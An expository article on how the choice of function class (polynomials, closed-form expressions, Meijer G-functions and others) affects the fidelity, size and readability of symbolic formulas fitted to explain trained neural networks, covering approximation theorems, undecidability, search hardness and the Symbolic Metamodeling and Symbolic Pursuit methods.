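# Choosing a function class for readable symbolic explanations of neural networks

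## What a symbolic explanation is, and where the choice of functions enters

A symbolic explanation is a formula that replaces a trained machine-learning model, or one part of it, so that a person can read what the model computes. A neural network computes its output from its inputs using thousands or billions of numerical weights, and a person can learn very little by looking at them. A formula can fit on one line, and a reader can see which inputs appear in it, differentiate it, find where it rises and falls, and work out a prediction by hand. The formula rarely matches the model exactly. How close it can come depends on the function class, the set of functions the formula may contain, which someone chooses before fitting starts.

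Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, illustrate symbolic explanation with an imagined network that predicts the risk of heart disease from age (x₁) and blood pressure (x₂), which they describe with the formula x₁x₂(1 − x₂·exp(−x₁)). They treat the network as a black box, which means they can feed it inputs and record its outputs but don't look inside. A formula fitted to imitate a black box is a symbolic surrogate (they call it a "metamodel", a model of a model), and its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's. Most of these formulas are closed-form expressions, meaning finite combinations of named functions, constants and arithmetic operations. Whether an expression is closed-form therefore depends on which functions have names. The infinite sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … counts only because mathematicians named it exp(x).

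### The fitting problem

Write f for the trained model, g for a candidate formula and G for the function class. Alaa and van der Schaar look for the g in G that minimises

∫ (g(x) − f(x))² dx,

the squared gap between formula and model, added up over all inputs x, with every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The class enters at a single point, the requirement that g belong to G.

Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a real network, so their algorithm draws input points uniformly at random, queries the model at each one and averages the squared gaps. Uniform sampling gives a ninety-year-old with a child's blood pressure the same weight as a typical patient. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) weights the integral by how often each input occurs, which can change which formula scores best. In both versions the score measures average agreement. *Trustworthy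 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from exact equivalence, where surrogate and model agree at every point of the domain. How hard exact equivalence is to enforce depends strongly on the classes involved.

Squared error depends on the units of the output, which makes it hard to compare across problems. Most papers therefore report R², which is 1 minus the formula's summed squared error divided by the summed squared deviation of the target from its mean. A perfect formula scores 1, one that does only as well as always predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When R² measures fidelity, the target is the model's output f(x) rather than the true labels. Because R² pools all inputs, a formula can score fairly well overall and still fit poorly in some region. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted a linear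 surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. Its fidelity was about 0.65 on the middle 80 percent of incomes, where the network had been trained, and 0.29 on the lowest tenth.

### Explaining a model and discovering a law

Fitting a formula to measured values y is a different problem from fitting one to a network's outputs f(x). In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) write the two problems in nearly the same notation. Symbolic regression on raw data minimises the error against the labels, while metamodelling minimises it against a trained model. The formulas can come from the same class, but the two problems differ in what counts as a mistake. If a network has picked up a spurious effect of postcode, a good explanation of the network includes that effect, but a good law for y leaves it out.

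The two uses are easy to confuse because researchers also fit networks when looking for laws of nature. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) fit a network to data, use its derivatives to detect where the problem splits into simpler parts, and then search for a formula for each part. They call the network a surrogate too, but their network stands in for the data, and the formula is meant to describe nature.

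On a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's network reached an R² of 0.87 against the true costs. A linear surrogate matched the network with a fidelity of 0.92 but scored 0.67 against the true costs, below the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data. This is one small network on one dataset, and he gives no error bars, so the size of the gap between fidelity and accuracy deserves little weight. But because such a gap can occur, a fidelity score can't be read as evidence about insurance costs.

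### Nested classes

Alaa and van der Schaar arrange the candidates for G in a chain, each class containing the one before:

polynomial ⊂ algebraic ⊂ closed-form ⊂ analytic.

Polynomials use only addition and multiplication of inputs and constants. Algebraic expressions add division and roots, as in x/(x + 1)². Closed-form expressions bring in exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Analytic functions are those that equal a convergent power series around each point, and they take in special functions such as the Bessel functions, which physicists meet in the vibration of a drum. (The chain is a little loose. The square root is algebraic but has no power series at zero.)

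When one function class contains another, as closed-form expressions contain polynomials, the best fit in the larger class is at least as good as the best fit in the smaller one. If fidelity were all that mattered, we would always choose the largest class available. The only reasons to choose a smaller class are that its functions are easier to read or that it is easier to search.

Alaa and van der Schaar argue that the choice of G should depend on who will read the explanation. They suggest that people in experimental physics would find Bessel functions interpretable, so G can be the analytic functions, while in medicine one might restrict G to algebraic expressions. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, makes the same point with the dilogarithm, a special function that looks commonplace to a particle physicist and very strange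 to someone who works on fluids. This seems right, but Alaa and van der Schaar did not test it on readers. They also did not follow it strictly, since for their own medical example, a model of breast-cancer mortality, they set G to the closed-form expressions rather than only the algebraic ones.

### How a search builds formulas

After choosing a class, one must still find a good formula in it. The usual method is symbolic regression, which searches over the structure of a formula and its constants together. The user supplies a list of primitives, the functions and operations that the search may combine, and in practice chooses the class by choosing this list. The software stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Expression size is the number of nodes in that tree, so 3.2 + x₁ has size 3. Size is a rough proxy for readability,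 and other measures of complexity exist.

Most symbolic regression uses genetic programming, which imitates breeding. The program starts with a population of small random trees. Cranmer's open-source package PySR keeps forty populations of a thousand trees each by default. It draws a few trees at random, usually picks the best-scoring one, and makes an altered copy. A mutation changes one piece of a tree, such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication. A crossover swaps branches between two trees. *A Search for the Underlying Equation Governing Similar Systems* (2019) gives an example in which x + c·cos y and eˣ + sin y exchange branches to become x + eˣ and c·cos y + sin y. New trees replace old ones, and the cycle repeats. Breeding finds structures tolerably well but is poor at finding constants. John Koza, who popularised the method in 1992, drew constants at random and relied on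 selection to keep the good ones. Later programs hold the tree fixed and tune its constants by numerical optimisation, a step that *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) describes as computationally demanding and often ill-conditioned. After each round of breeding, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and then tunes their constants.

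Symbolic regression is NP-hard, as the doctoral thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out, so no known method finds the best formula efficiently in every case. A disappointing formula may therefore mean that the function class contains no good one or that the search missed one. Adding primitives makes the class more likely to contain a good formula, but it also makes the search more likely to miss it.

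Someone who accepts a tool's default functions has still chosen a function class. *SymTorch* (2026), which distils neural networks into formulas using PySR, starts with five primitives: addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential. It also assigns sine and exponential three units of complexity each. Someone who suspects a logarithm or a square root in the network has to add it to the primitives. Alaa and van der Schaar avoid the need for a list of primitives by tuning a single function, the Meijer G-function, which can take the form of most familiar functions.

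### An example worked through

Crabbe and colleagues motivate their method with a thought experiment about the Cox model, a standard tool for survival data. The black box is the part of the model that depends on a patient's features, exp(z), where z is a weighted sum of those features. A method restricted to linear formulas might return 1 + z, and one restricted to quadratics might return 1 + z + z²/2.

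| z | exp(z) | 1 + z | 1 + z + z²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1 | 1.105 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5 | 13 |

Near zero, the model, the line and the quadratic agree closely. At z = 2 the model gives 7.39, the line 3 and the quadratic 5, and the errors keep growing as z increases. A class that contains exp can match the model with one term and no error. That expression is also the shortest. Counting z as a single variable, exp(z) has two nodes, 1 + z has three, and the quadratic has nine. *SymTorch*'s extra penalty for exp raises the complexity of exp(z) to four, which is still less than half that of the quadratic.

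The comparison somewhat understates how well polynomials can fit, because both are expansions around zero, while fitting means finding the best formula over the whole range. If z runs evenly from 0 to 2, the line with the least squared error is about 0.19 + 3z, with an R² of 0.94. The best quadratic, roughly 1.17 + 0.08z + 1.46z², reaches 0.998. Anyone who looked only at fidelity would accept that quadratic, but its coefficients don't show that each unit step in z multiplies the output by 2.72, which a reader can learn from exp(z). The quadratic also fails badly outside the fitted range. At z = 4 it gives about 25, while the model gives 55.

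If the model is instead 2z − z² over the same range, which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls, the quadratic class fits it exactly. One exponential term plus a constant can only rise or only fall, so even with the best constants its R² is about 0.34. Changing the target has reversed the ranking. Both classes, or at least their simplest members, fit some targets poorly. Eshbaugh trained a network on x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the curve with an R² of 0.98, but the linear surrogate of the network had an R² of −0.01. With sine among the primitives, the formula x·sin(x) has only four nodes.

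So no small class is best for every model. The class of closed-form expressions is large enough to contain all three answers, but the search then has far more candidates to get through and more ways to return something close to the model but unreadable. It helps to know which functions trained models tend to resemble and which ones the intended reader can follow.

### What each kind of evidence can show

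Proofs establish which functions a class contains and how well its best member can approximate a given kind of function. A theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, which no experiment can do. But a proof that a good approximation exists does not guarantee that a search will find it in reasonable time, or that the formula will be short enough to read.

In tests with a known answer, experimenters choose a formula, hide it from the method, run the method on the formula's outputs and compare the result with the original. These are the only tests that let anyone tell the right formula from a close imitation, such as the quadratic above. However, the results depend on which targets the experimenters pick, and a class that contains exp will do very well on a list of exponentials.

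Trained models usually have no true formula to recover. Experimenters can still measure a formula's fidelity and size, compare function classes on the same network, and check the formula in regions the fit did not cover. These tests give the most direct evidence on whether a function class suits real networks, but they don't show whether anyone understands the resulting formula.

Finding out whether an explanation is readable requires testing it with people. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a ranking of evaluation methods by the researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In the strongest, experts use the explanation in their actual task. A weaker one gives lay people a simplified task, and the weakest involves no people and scores a formal proxy, such as expression size. Studies with readers can show whether a shorter formula, or one without unfamiliar functions, helps a person predict what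 the model will do. Their results may not apply to readers with different backgrounds, since a physicist is likely to be more comfortable with Bessel functions than a nurse is.

Finally, case reports describe a team that fitted a formula to a model it cared about and then used the formula. One good case shows that a class can yield a usable formula on a real problem. It cannot give a success rate, because teams that got an unreadable formula may not have reported it, and few teams try a second class on the same model.

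## Mathematical results on what a function class can express

Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function of several variables can be built exactly from addition and functions of one variable. The formulas his theorem provides are extremely hard to read, even though people understand addition and can read a one-variable function off a graph. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing a function class for readable explanations.

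### Kolmogorov's superposition theorem

For a continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, Kolmogorov's formula is

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σᵢ gᵢ( Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xⱼ) ), with i running from 1 to 2d + 1 and j from 1 to d.

Each inner function hᵢⱼ takes one input, and each outer function gᵢ takes a single number, the sum of inner function outputs. The formula has 5 outer and 10 inner functions for two inputs, and 21 outer and 210 inner functions for ten.

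Some functions have a simple decomposition of this kind. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which needs only squares and linear functions. Most functions have no decomposition this simple, so to cover them all Kolmogorov used a construction that works like a lookup table. Each inner sum divides the box of possible inputs into small patches with thin gaps between them, and maps each patch to its own short interval on the number line. The outer function maps each interval to a share of the value that f takes on the corresponding patch. Points in the gaps would get a wrong value, so the formula uses 2d + 1 shifted versions of the division, arranged so that every point lies inside a patch in most of them. Repeating this with ever finer patches brings the error down to zero.

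The inner functions are therefore the same for every f with the same number of inputs, whether the network predicts house prices or heart disease. A reader can learn nothing about the model from them, because everything specific to it is in the outer functions. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (Odrzywołek, 2026) describes the outer function as a lookup function that is highly irregular even when f is smooth, and adds that no choice of inner functions makes all the outer functions smooth. Anatoli Vitushkin had already shown in 1954 that some functions of several variables cannot be assembled from equally smooth functions of fewer variables, so a different proof could not avoid the roughness. No formula built from exp, sin and a few constants can express such an outer function, and its graph would show detail at every magnification.

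Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, call the full formula impractical even for a moderate number of inputs. They keep its structure but use fewer than 2d + 1 sums, connect each sum to only some of the inputs, and draw the one-variable functions from five simple families, such as a·exp(−bx) and a·sin(bx + c). A person might be able to read the resulting formula, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it can match the model, because that guarantee depended on the irregular functions they left out.

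### Is the theorem relevant to networks?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987 that Kolmogorov's formula has the form of a layered neural network. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio replied in 1989 with a paper subtitled *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. They objected that the inner functions are too rough for a network to represent usefully. They also argued that the outer functions change with f, whereas a network has units of a fixed form and learns only the weights, so finding the outer functions would be at least as hard as finding f.

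Věra Kůrková answered both objections in 1991 in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*. They assume that the network must reproduce f exactly, but networks only have to approximate it. She replaced each of Kolmogorov's one-variable functions with a weighted sum of sigmoids, the S-shaped curves that many networks of the time used as units. Such sums can approximate any continuous curve, however rough, as closely as desired. She showed that the small errors stay small when the sums are combined, and derived an upper limit on the number of units needed.

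Her answer seems right for approximation, which is all that a symbolic surrogate needs, but it doesn't make the formula readable. The sigmoids still have to approximate the address-book functions, and a closer match requires more units to capture finer detail. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which a later section covers, use the formula's layout but learn smooth curves in place of those functions.

### Many classes can approximate anything

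Kůrková's argument rests on density, a property that many classes have. A class is dense in the continuous functions if, for any continuous target on a bounded domain and any tolerance, some member of the class stays within that tolerance of the target everywhere on the domain. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that the polynomials are dense on an interval. Marshall Stone later extended this result, in what is now called the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, to any family of continuous functions that contains the constants, is closed under addition and multiplication, and includes, for any two points of the domain, a function that takes different values at them.

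Polynomials meet Stone's condition. So do weighted sums of exponentials such as exp(2x₁ − x₂), because the product of two exponentials is another exponential. Any class that contains the polynomials is also dense. This includes all four classes in Alaa and van der Schaar's chain, from polynomials up to analytic functions, so density is no reason to prefer one of them to another.

Function classes differ in how large a formula they need to approximate the same function. One example is |x| for x between −1 and 1. Many trained networks contain sharp corners like the one at zero, because their units compute max(0, x). Sergei Bernstein showed in 1914 that the best polynomial approximation of degree n has a maximum error of about 0.28/n, so an error of 0.001 requires a degree of about 280. Donald Newman found in 1964 that ratios of two polynomials do far better. Their error shrinks roughly like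 8·exp(−π√n), so degree 8 is about enough for the same accuracy. If the primitives include a square root, √(x²) represents |x| exactly with four nodes.

Polynomials get even longer with more inputs. A full polynomial of degree 5 in ten inputs has 3,003 coefficients. Projection pursuit, an older method, builds an approximation by adding up ridge functions, which are one-variable functions applied to weighted sums of the inputs. Statisticians usually take these functions to be splines, which are polynomial pieces joined end to end. Splines are quick to fit, but Crabbe and colleagues make the related complaint that the result often has many terms and that a single term often has no natural interpretation.

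Density also holds only on a bounded domain. Formulas built from real exponentials, logarithms and arithmetic can approximate sin(x) as closely as one likes between 0 and 100. But as Odrzywołek recounts, G. H. Hardy proved that no such formula equals sin(x) on the whole real line, because the sine oscillates forever and any such formula eventually stops oscillating.

### A short formula that fits anything

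If approximation is available almost everywhere and size is what differs, it is tempting to pick whichever class gives the shortest formula. Steven Piantadosi published a counterexample in 2018 in *One parameter is always enough*, and Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, worked out how to construct it for any dataset. The formula is

f(x) = sin²(2^(τx) · arcsin √α).

Here x is the position of a data point in a list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is a whole number that sets the precision, and α is the only constant fitted to the data. The formula has twelve nodes when drawn as a tree. For any finite list of values between 0 and 1, some α makes the formula reproduce the whole list.

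The trick is easiest to see in decimal. To store 0.31, 0.47 and 0.82 in a single number, write their digits one after another as 0.314782. The number itself is close to the first value. Multiply it by 100 and drop the whole part, and 0.4782 is left, which is close to the second. Doing this once more gives 0.82. Boué's construction does the same in binary with τ digits per value. Dropping the whole part would put a visible jump in the formula, so he lets the sine do it, since adding full turns to an angle leaves its sine unchanged. (The values have to be transformed before they are stored, so that the sine returns them correctly.)

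With τ = 8, fifty data points need an α of about 120 decimal digits, and a thousand need about 2,400. Boué found values of α that reproduce drawings of animals, a recording of a voice greeting the world, and small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each. He also stored 95 daily prices of the S&P 500 share index in about 230 digits. The formula returns random prices after the ninety-fifth day because the digits run out.

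This matters for surrogates because a search compares the formula and the network only at the sampled points. If those points are numbered, the twelve-node formula can match the network at all of them to within about 0.025 (for τ = 8, with outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1) while containing no information about the network anywhere else. Expression size doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts α as one node however many digits α has. Boué suggests measuring complexity by how far a description can be compressed, which would take the digits into account.

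A search program is unlikely to find the full trick, because a 64-bit floating-point number holds only 53 significant bits, enough for six values at eight bits each. Milder versions are still a real risk. A sine with unbounded frequency can pass close to many scattered points, and the resulting formula looks short and harmless.

### One operator for a whole calculator

Counting the primitives is no better a guide to readability than counting the constants. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that one operation can replace all the keys of a scientific calculator. The operation is

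eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y),

and apart from the input variables it needs only the constant 1. Setting y = 1 makes the logarithm vanish, so exp(x) is eml(x, 1). The logarithm takes three steps:

1. eml(1, x) = e − ln x.
2. Put that in the first slot, with 1 in the second. The result is exp(e − ln x), which equals eᵉ/x.
3. Put that in the second slot, with 1 in the first. The result is e − ln(eᵉ/x) = e − e + ln x = ln x.

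Written out, ln x is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), which has seven nodes. Subtraction follows from the two functions already built. As Cook (2026), in *Mathematical minimalism*, sets out, x − y is eml(ln x, exp y), because the outer exponential undoes the logarithm and the outer logarithm undoes the exponential. In full it reads

eml(eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), eml(y, 1)),

with eleven nodes. The table gives the shortest forms that Odrzywołek's computer search found for the basic operations, together with the double exponential, which is simply exp applied twice.

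| Formula | Nodes with the usual primitives | Nodes with eml and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 2 | 3 |
| exp(exp(x)) | 3 | 5 |
| ln(x) | 2 | 7 |
| x − y | 3 | 11 |
| x · y | 3 | 17 |
| x + y | 3 | 19 |

The paper doesn't print its expressions for sine and cosine because they are too large. Its conversion program produces an expression for π with 193 nodes, and a direct search of expressions with up to 53 nodes found none for π.

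The class of functions is the same as the calculator's, but the ranking of formulas by size is quite different. With the usual primitives, x + 1 and exp(exp(x)) have three nodes each. With eml, exp(exp(x)) has five and x + 1 has nineteen, so a search that preferred small eml trees would try exp(exp(x)) long before x + 1. Expression size therefore depends on the list of primitives, and comparing sizes from two tools with different lists is close to meaningless.

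The result is narrower than the phrase "all elementary functions" suggests. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *EML Operator*, notes that it holds for a fixed list of calculator functions and may use complex numbers in intermediate steps. Hardy's theorem makes complex numbers unavoidable for the sine. Some of the short forms also rely on treating ln 0 as minus infinity, which some programming languages don't allow. Mathematicians who study integration also count the roots of any polynomial equation as elementary, but Odrzywołek states that eml cannot express the roots of a general fifth-degree equation.

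### Deciding whether two formulas are the same function

A rich class also makes explanations harder to compare. Genetic programming is random, so two runs on the same network often return formulas that look different, and someone then has to check whether they describe the same function.

Checking whether two polynomials with exact rational coefficients are the same function is routine. Multiplying out, collecting terms and putting them in a fixed order gives each polynomial's canonical form, and two polynomials are the same function exactly when their canonical forms match. For instance, (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² becomes 4x. The procedure always finishes, but it can take a long time. For example, (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)⋯(x₂₀ + 1) expands to more than a million terms.

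Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula built from exp, sin, the absolute value, arithmetic and a few constants such as π is zero everywhere. It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether two such formulas are equal, since they are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of computer algebra, records that Richardson's use of the absolute value was somewhat controversial at the time. Without the absolute value, his theorem states that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula is ever negative.

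Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches a proof that shows what sine and absolute value each contribute. It starts from equations such as x³ + y³ = z³ + 5, where p is a polynomial with integer coefficients and one asks whether p = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can answer this for every p. Now take the function

L = −2 + 4p² + G · Σ sin²(πxᵢ),

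where G is a positive polynomial that grows very fast. Each sine is zero exactly when xᵢ is a whole number. At a whole-number solution of p = 0 everything but the −2 disappears, so L = −2. If there is no such solution, p² is at least 1 at every whole-number point and L is at least 2 there. Elsewhere the sine term, magnified by G, keeps L above 1. An algorithm that could tell whether L ever goes negative would therefore solve Matiyasevich's problem, which is impossible. The absolute value turns this into a question about equality, because |L| and L are the same function exactly when L is never negative.

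This version does not use exponentials. Poonen also reports that one input is enough, with formulas built from whole numbers, x, addition, multiplication and sine. The difficulty comes from sine rather than from expressiveness in general. For polynomials, Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides both equalities and inequalities. In 1996, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie gave an algorithm that also handles real exponentials if Schanuel's conjecture holds. This unproved conjecture rules out coincidences between exponentials. Without it, nobody knows how to decide whether exp(exp(r)) + exp(s) + t is exactly zero for given fractions r, s and t.

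Richardson's theorem also limits simplification. A program that always returned the shortest form of a formula would reduce every formula that is identically zero to 0. It would therefore detect all such formulas, which no algorithm can do in general. Simplifiers have to rely on rules of thumb, and they sometimes leave a formula longer than necessary.

The theorem is less limiting in practice than it may seem. It rules out a single method for comparing every pair of formulas, but most pairs that come up are easy. If two formulas differ, evaluating both at a few random inputs will usually reveal it. The proof also relies on the sine function's infinitely many zeros, so it needs inputs that range over the whole number line, whereas a surrogate is used on a bounded range. Division can bring the problem back, however, because 1/x maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto one of infinite length. The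 constants in a fitted formula are also only estimates, so it is more useful to ask whether two explanations agree within some tolerance, which numerical checks can usually determine. Users of a rich function class still lose the certainty that polynomials offer about whether two formulas are equal.

### What the hardness of the search implies

In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022), Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved that finding the best formula is NP-hard. They started from the known hard problem of deciding whether whole numbers from a given list, with repeats allowed, can add up to a target total.

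For example, suppose a dataset has one row, with inputs 6, 10 and 15 and target 43, and addition is the only primitive, with no constants. The formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits exactly, because 18 + 10 + 15 = 43. If the target were 29, no formula would fit, because no sum of 6s, 10s and 15s equals 29. A method that always found the best formula would therefore solve every problem of this kind, including those with many very large numbers. In 2024, Jinglu Song and colleagues gave another proof by treating formulas as trees inside a larger graph of symbols.

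Both proofs concern the worst case as problems grow without limit. Readable formulas are small, and a computer can try every small formula. Suppose the primitives are *SymTorch*'s five (addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential) and each leaf of the expression tree is one of two inputs or a constant. There are then 1,431 trees with exactly five nodes and about 2.9 million with nine or fewer, many of them duplicates such as x + y and y + x. A computer can check that many, and Odrzywołek discovered eml by this kind of enumeration, usually up to nine symbols. At exactly twenty nodes there are more than a thousand trillion trees, too many to enumerate. With more inputs or primitives, enumeration becomes infeasible at smaller sizes, which is a practical argument for a short list of primitives.

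Enumeration covers every structure, but any constants in a tree must still be tuned, and the tuning can settle on poor values that make a good structure look bad. Methods that learn the structure by gradual adjustment have a similar weakness. *Why Architecture Choice Matters in Symbolic Regression* (Gupta, 2026) found that such training can miss a formula even when the class contains it.

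## The Meijer G-function: one adjustable family for most familiar functions

Genetic programming builds formulas from a list of primitives chosen in advance. Alaa and van der Schaar replaced the list with the Meijer G-function, which Cornelis Meijer introduced in 1936. It takes one input and has several adjustable parameters. At particular settings it becomes exp(−x), log(1 + x), a cosine, a Bessel function or nearly any other named function of one variable. A computer can therefore search for a formula by tuning these parameters instead of rearranging expression trees. However, almost every other setting gives a function nobody recognises.

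### The definition

The G-function is an integral of gamma functions. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(k) = (k − 1)! when k is a positive whole number. It grows without limit near 0, −1, −2 and so on, and these points are its poles. In the form that Crabbe and colleagues print, the definition is

G(z) = (1/2πi) ∫ zˢ · N(s)/D(s) ds, where

N(s) = Γ(b₁ − s) ⋯ Γ(b_m − s) · Γ(1 − a₁ + s) ⋯ Γ(1 − a_n + s),

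D(s) = Γ(1 − b_{m+1} + s) ⋯ Γ(1 − b_q + s) · Γ(a_{n+1} − s) ⋯ Γ(a_p − s).

There are p parameters called a and q called b, all of them real numbers. The whole numbers m and n say how many of them go on top: the first m of the b's and the first n of the a's appear in N, and the rest appear in D. The integral runs along a path through the complex numbers that keeps the poles of the Γ(b − s) factors on one side and those of the Γ(1 − a + s) factors on the other. (Alaa and van der Schaar and Abroshan and colleagues print Γ(a + s) in the last group of factors. This looks like a slip, because with that sign their own setting for the function x gives x/4.)

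In simple cases the integral equals a sum with one term for each pole on one side of the path. Setting m = q = 1, n = p = 0 and b₁ = 0 leaves Γ(−s) as the only gamma factor. Its poles are at s = 0, 1, 2, …, and the pole at s = k contributes (−1)ᵏzᵏ/k!. The sum is 1 − z + z²/2 − z³/6 + …, which is exp(−z). Changing b₁ to 2 raises every power by two, which gives z²·exp(−z).

| Function | m, n, p, q | a | b | Argument z |
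|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 | x |
| log(1 + x) | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | x |
| cos(x)/√π | 1, 0, 0, 2 | none | 0, ½ | x²/4 |
| sin(x)/√π | 1, 0, 0, 2 | none | ½, 0 | x²/4 |
| x | 0, 1, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | x |
| x² | 0, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 | x |

### Moving between functions by gradient descent

Once m, n, p and q are fixed, the G-function changes smoothly as the a's and b's change, so gradient descent can fit them. The program computes how the error responds to a small change in each parameter, adjusts them all slightly to lower the error, and repeats.

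For example, the cosine and the sine differ only in the order of the two b's. Halfway between them, at b = (¼, ¼), the function is √(x/2)·J₀(x), where J₀ is a Bessel function. A fit that starts at the cosine can move gradually through Bessel functions to the sine, as long as the error falls along the way. Ordinary symbolic regression has no functions in between, so it has to replace the cosine with another function and check whether the fit improves.

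Fitting a G-function is slow because it requires many evaluations, and Abroshan and colleagues report that each one takes about 1 to 4 seconds, depending on m, n, p and q. Gradient descent also can't change m, n, p and q, because they are whole numbers.

### Symbolic metamodeling

A G-function has one input, while most models have several. Alaa and van der Schaar start from Kolmogorov's formula and put a G-function in place of each of its one-variable functions:

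g(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢ( Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ(xⱼ) ).

They did not use this general form in practice. Their implementation has a single outer function and sets it to the identity, which returns its input unchanged. That leaves a plain sum of one-input functions, in which the effect of age is the same at every blood pressure. To let inputs interact, they add G-functions of pairwise products:

g(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ), with one term in the second sum for each pair of inputs.

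With d inputs, there are d single terms and d(d − 1)/2 pairs, for a total of d(d + 1)/2 terms. That is three terms for two inputs and 55 for ten.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Fix m, n, p and q, draw input points at random and query the model at each.
2. Adjust the parameters of all the terms together by gradient descent until the error stops falling.
3. Check whether every fitted function belongs to the class chosen for the reader, such as the closed-form expressions.
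4. If one doesn't, try small random changes to the parameters in search of a nearby setting that does.
5. If that fails too, replace the formula with a Chebyshev approximation, a polynomial that follows it closely over the whole range.

Crabbe and colleagues object that the result is long and that all its terms share one choice of m, n, p and q. Trying every combination of five choices for each of 55 terms would take 5⁵⁵ fits, about 3 × 10³⁸.

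### Symbolic Pursuit

Their own method, Symbolic Pursuit, adds one term at a time. Each term is a ridge function, a G-function applied to a weighted sum of the inputs:

g(x) = Σₖ wₖ · gₖ( [vₖ·x / (‖vₖ‖√d)]⁺ ).

Here vₖ lists the weights of the k-th term, vₖ·x is the weighted sum, ‖vₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and wₖ scales the whole term. The small plus sign means that negative values become zero. Crabbe and colleagues divide and cut in this way because a G-function can be undefined at 0 and at 1, and the scaling keeps its argument between the two. (The endpoints themselves can still occur, but shrinking the inputs slightly avoids the upper one.)

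The program fits one term to the model, subtracts it, fits a second term to what is left over (the residual), and continues until the fit is good enough. After adding each new term, it refits the earlier ones one at a time, each to whatever the other terms leave unexplained. This step is called back-fitting.

Michos (2021), in *Meijer-G Learning*, reimplemented the method in the Wolfram Language and found that back-fitting sometimes made the fit worse. He attributed this to his program starting each refit from a random point instead of from the current parameters. Whenever the fit got worse, he discarded the last round. He also found that the optimiser sometimes returned a term with an enormous weight when another setting with a much smaller weight fitted about as well and was usually closer to the function that had generated the data.

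For each term, the program has to choose m, n, p and q. Crabbe and colleagues narrow this choice with an inclusion lemma based on cancelling gamma factors. If b₁ equals a_p, the factor Γ(b₁ − s) in the numerator cancels Γ(a_p − s) in the denominator, which lowers m, p and q by one each. Cancelling a matching pair of + s factors lowers n, p and q instead. A large configuration of m, n, p and q therefore contains several smaller ones, which gradient descent can reach by making two parameters equal.

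Each cancellation lowers p and q together, so p − q never changes. The difference is −1 for exp(−x) and 0 for log(1 + x), so no single configuration can reduce to both by cancelling. Crabbe and colleagues use five configurations and prove that these cover the familiar functions, with the argument rescaled and the function multiplied by any power of z if needed. Michos lists the functions that each configuration covers.

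| m, n, p, q | Familiar functions covered |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | sin, cos, sinh, cosh |
| 0, 1, 3, 1 | x and its powers |
| 2, 1, 2, 3 | exp, gamma functions |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | log(1 + x), arcsin, arctan |
| 2, 0, 1, 3 | Bessel functions |

The program fits each new term five times, once per configuration, and keeps the best fit. The last configuration in the table already contains the first, by the cancellation rule, so four configurations would cover the same functions. Keeping the first may still help the search, because it has two parameters to tune instead of four.

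### What each method can represent

A G-function can take many shapes, but the way a method combines G-functions limits the formulas it can produce, and differentiation shows where those limits are.

Abroshan and colleagues state that symbolic metamodeling cannot represent x₁x₂x₃, and this is correct for the practical form. Differentiate any formula of that form with respect to x₁, then x₂, then x₃. Every term contains at most two of the three inputs, so every term disappears. Doing the same to x₁x₂x₃ leaves 1. Still, the approximation can be good. When the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best formula of the permitted shape is

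½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ⅛,

with an R² of 0.973. A fidelity score that high would satisfy most people, and nobody reading the formula would guess that the model multiplies three numbers.

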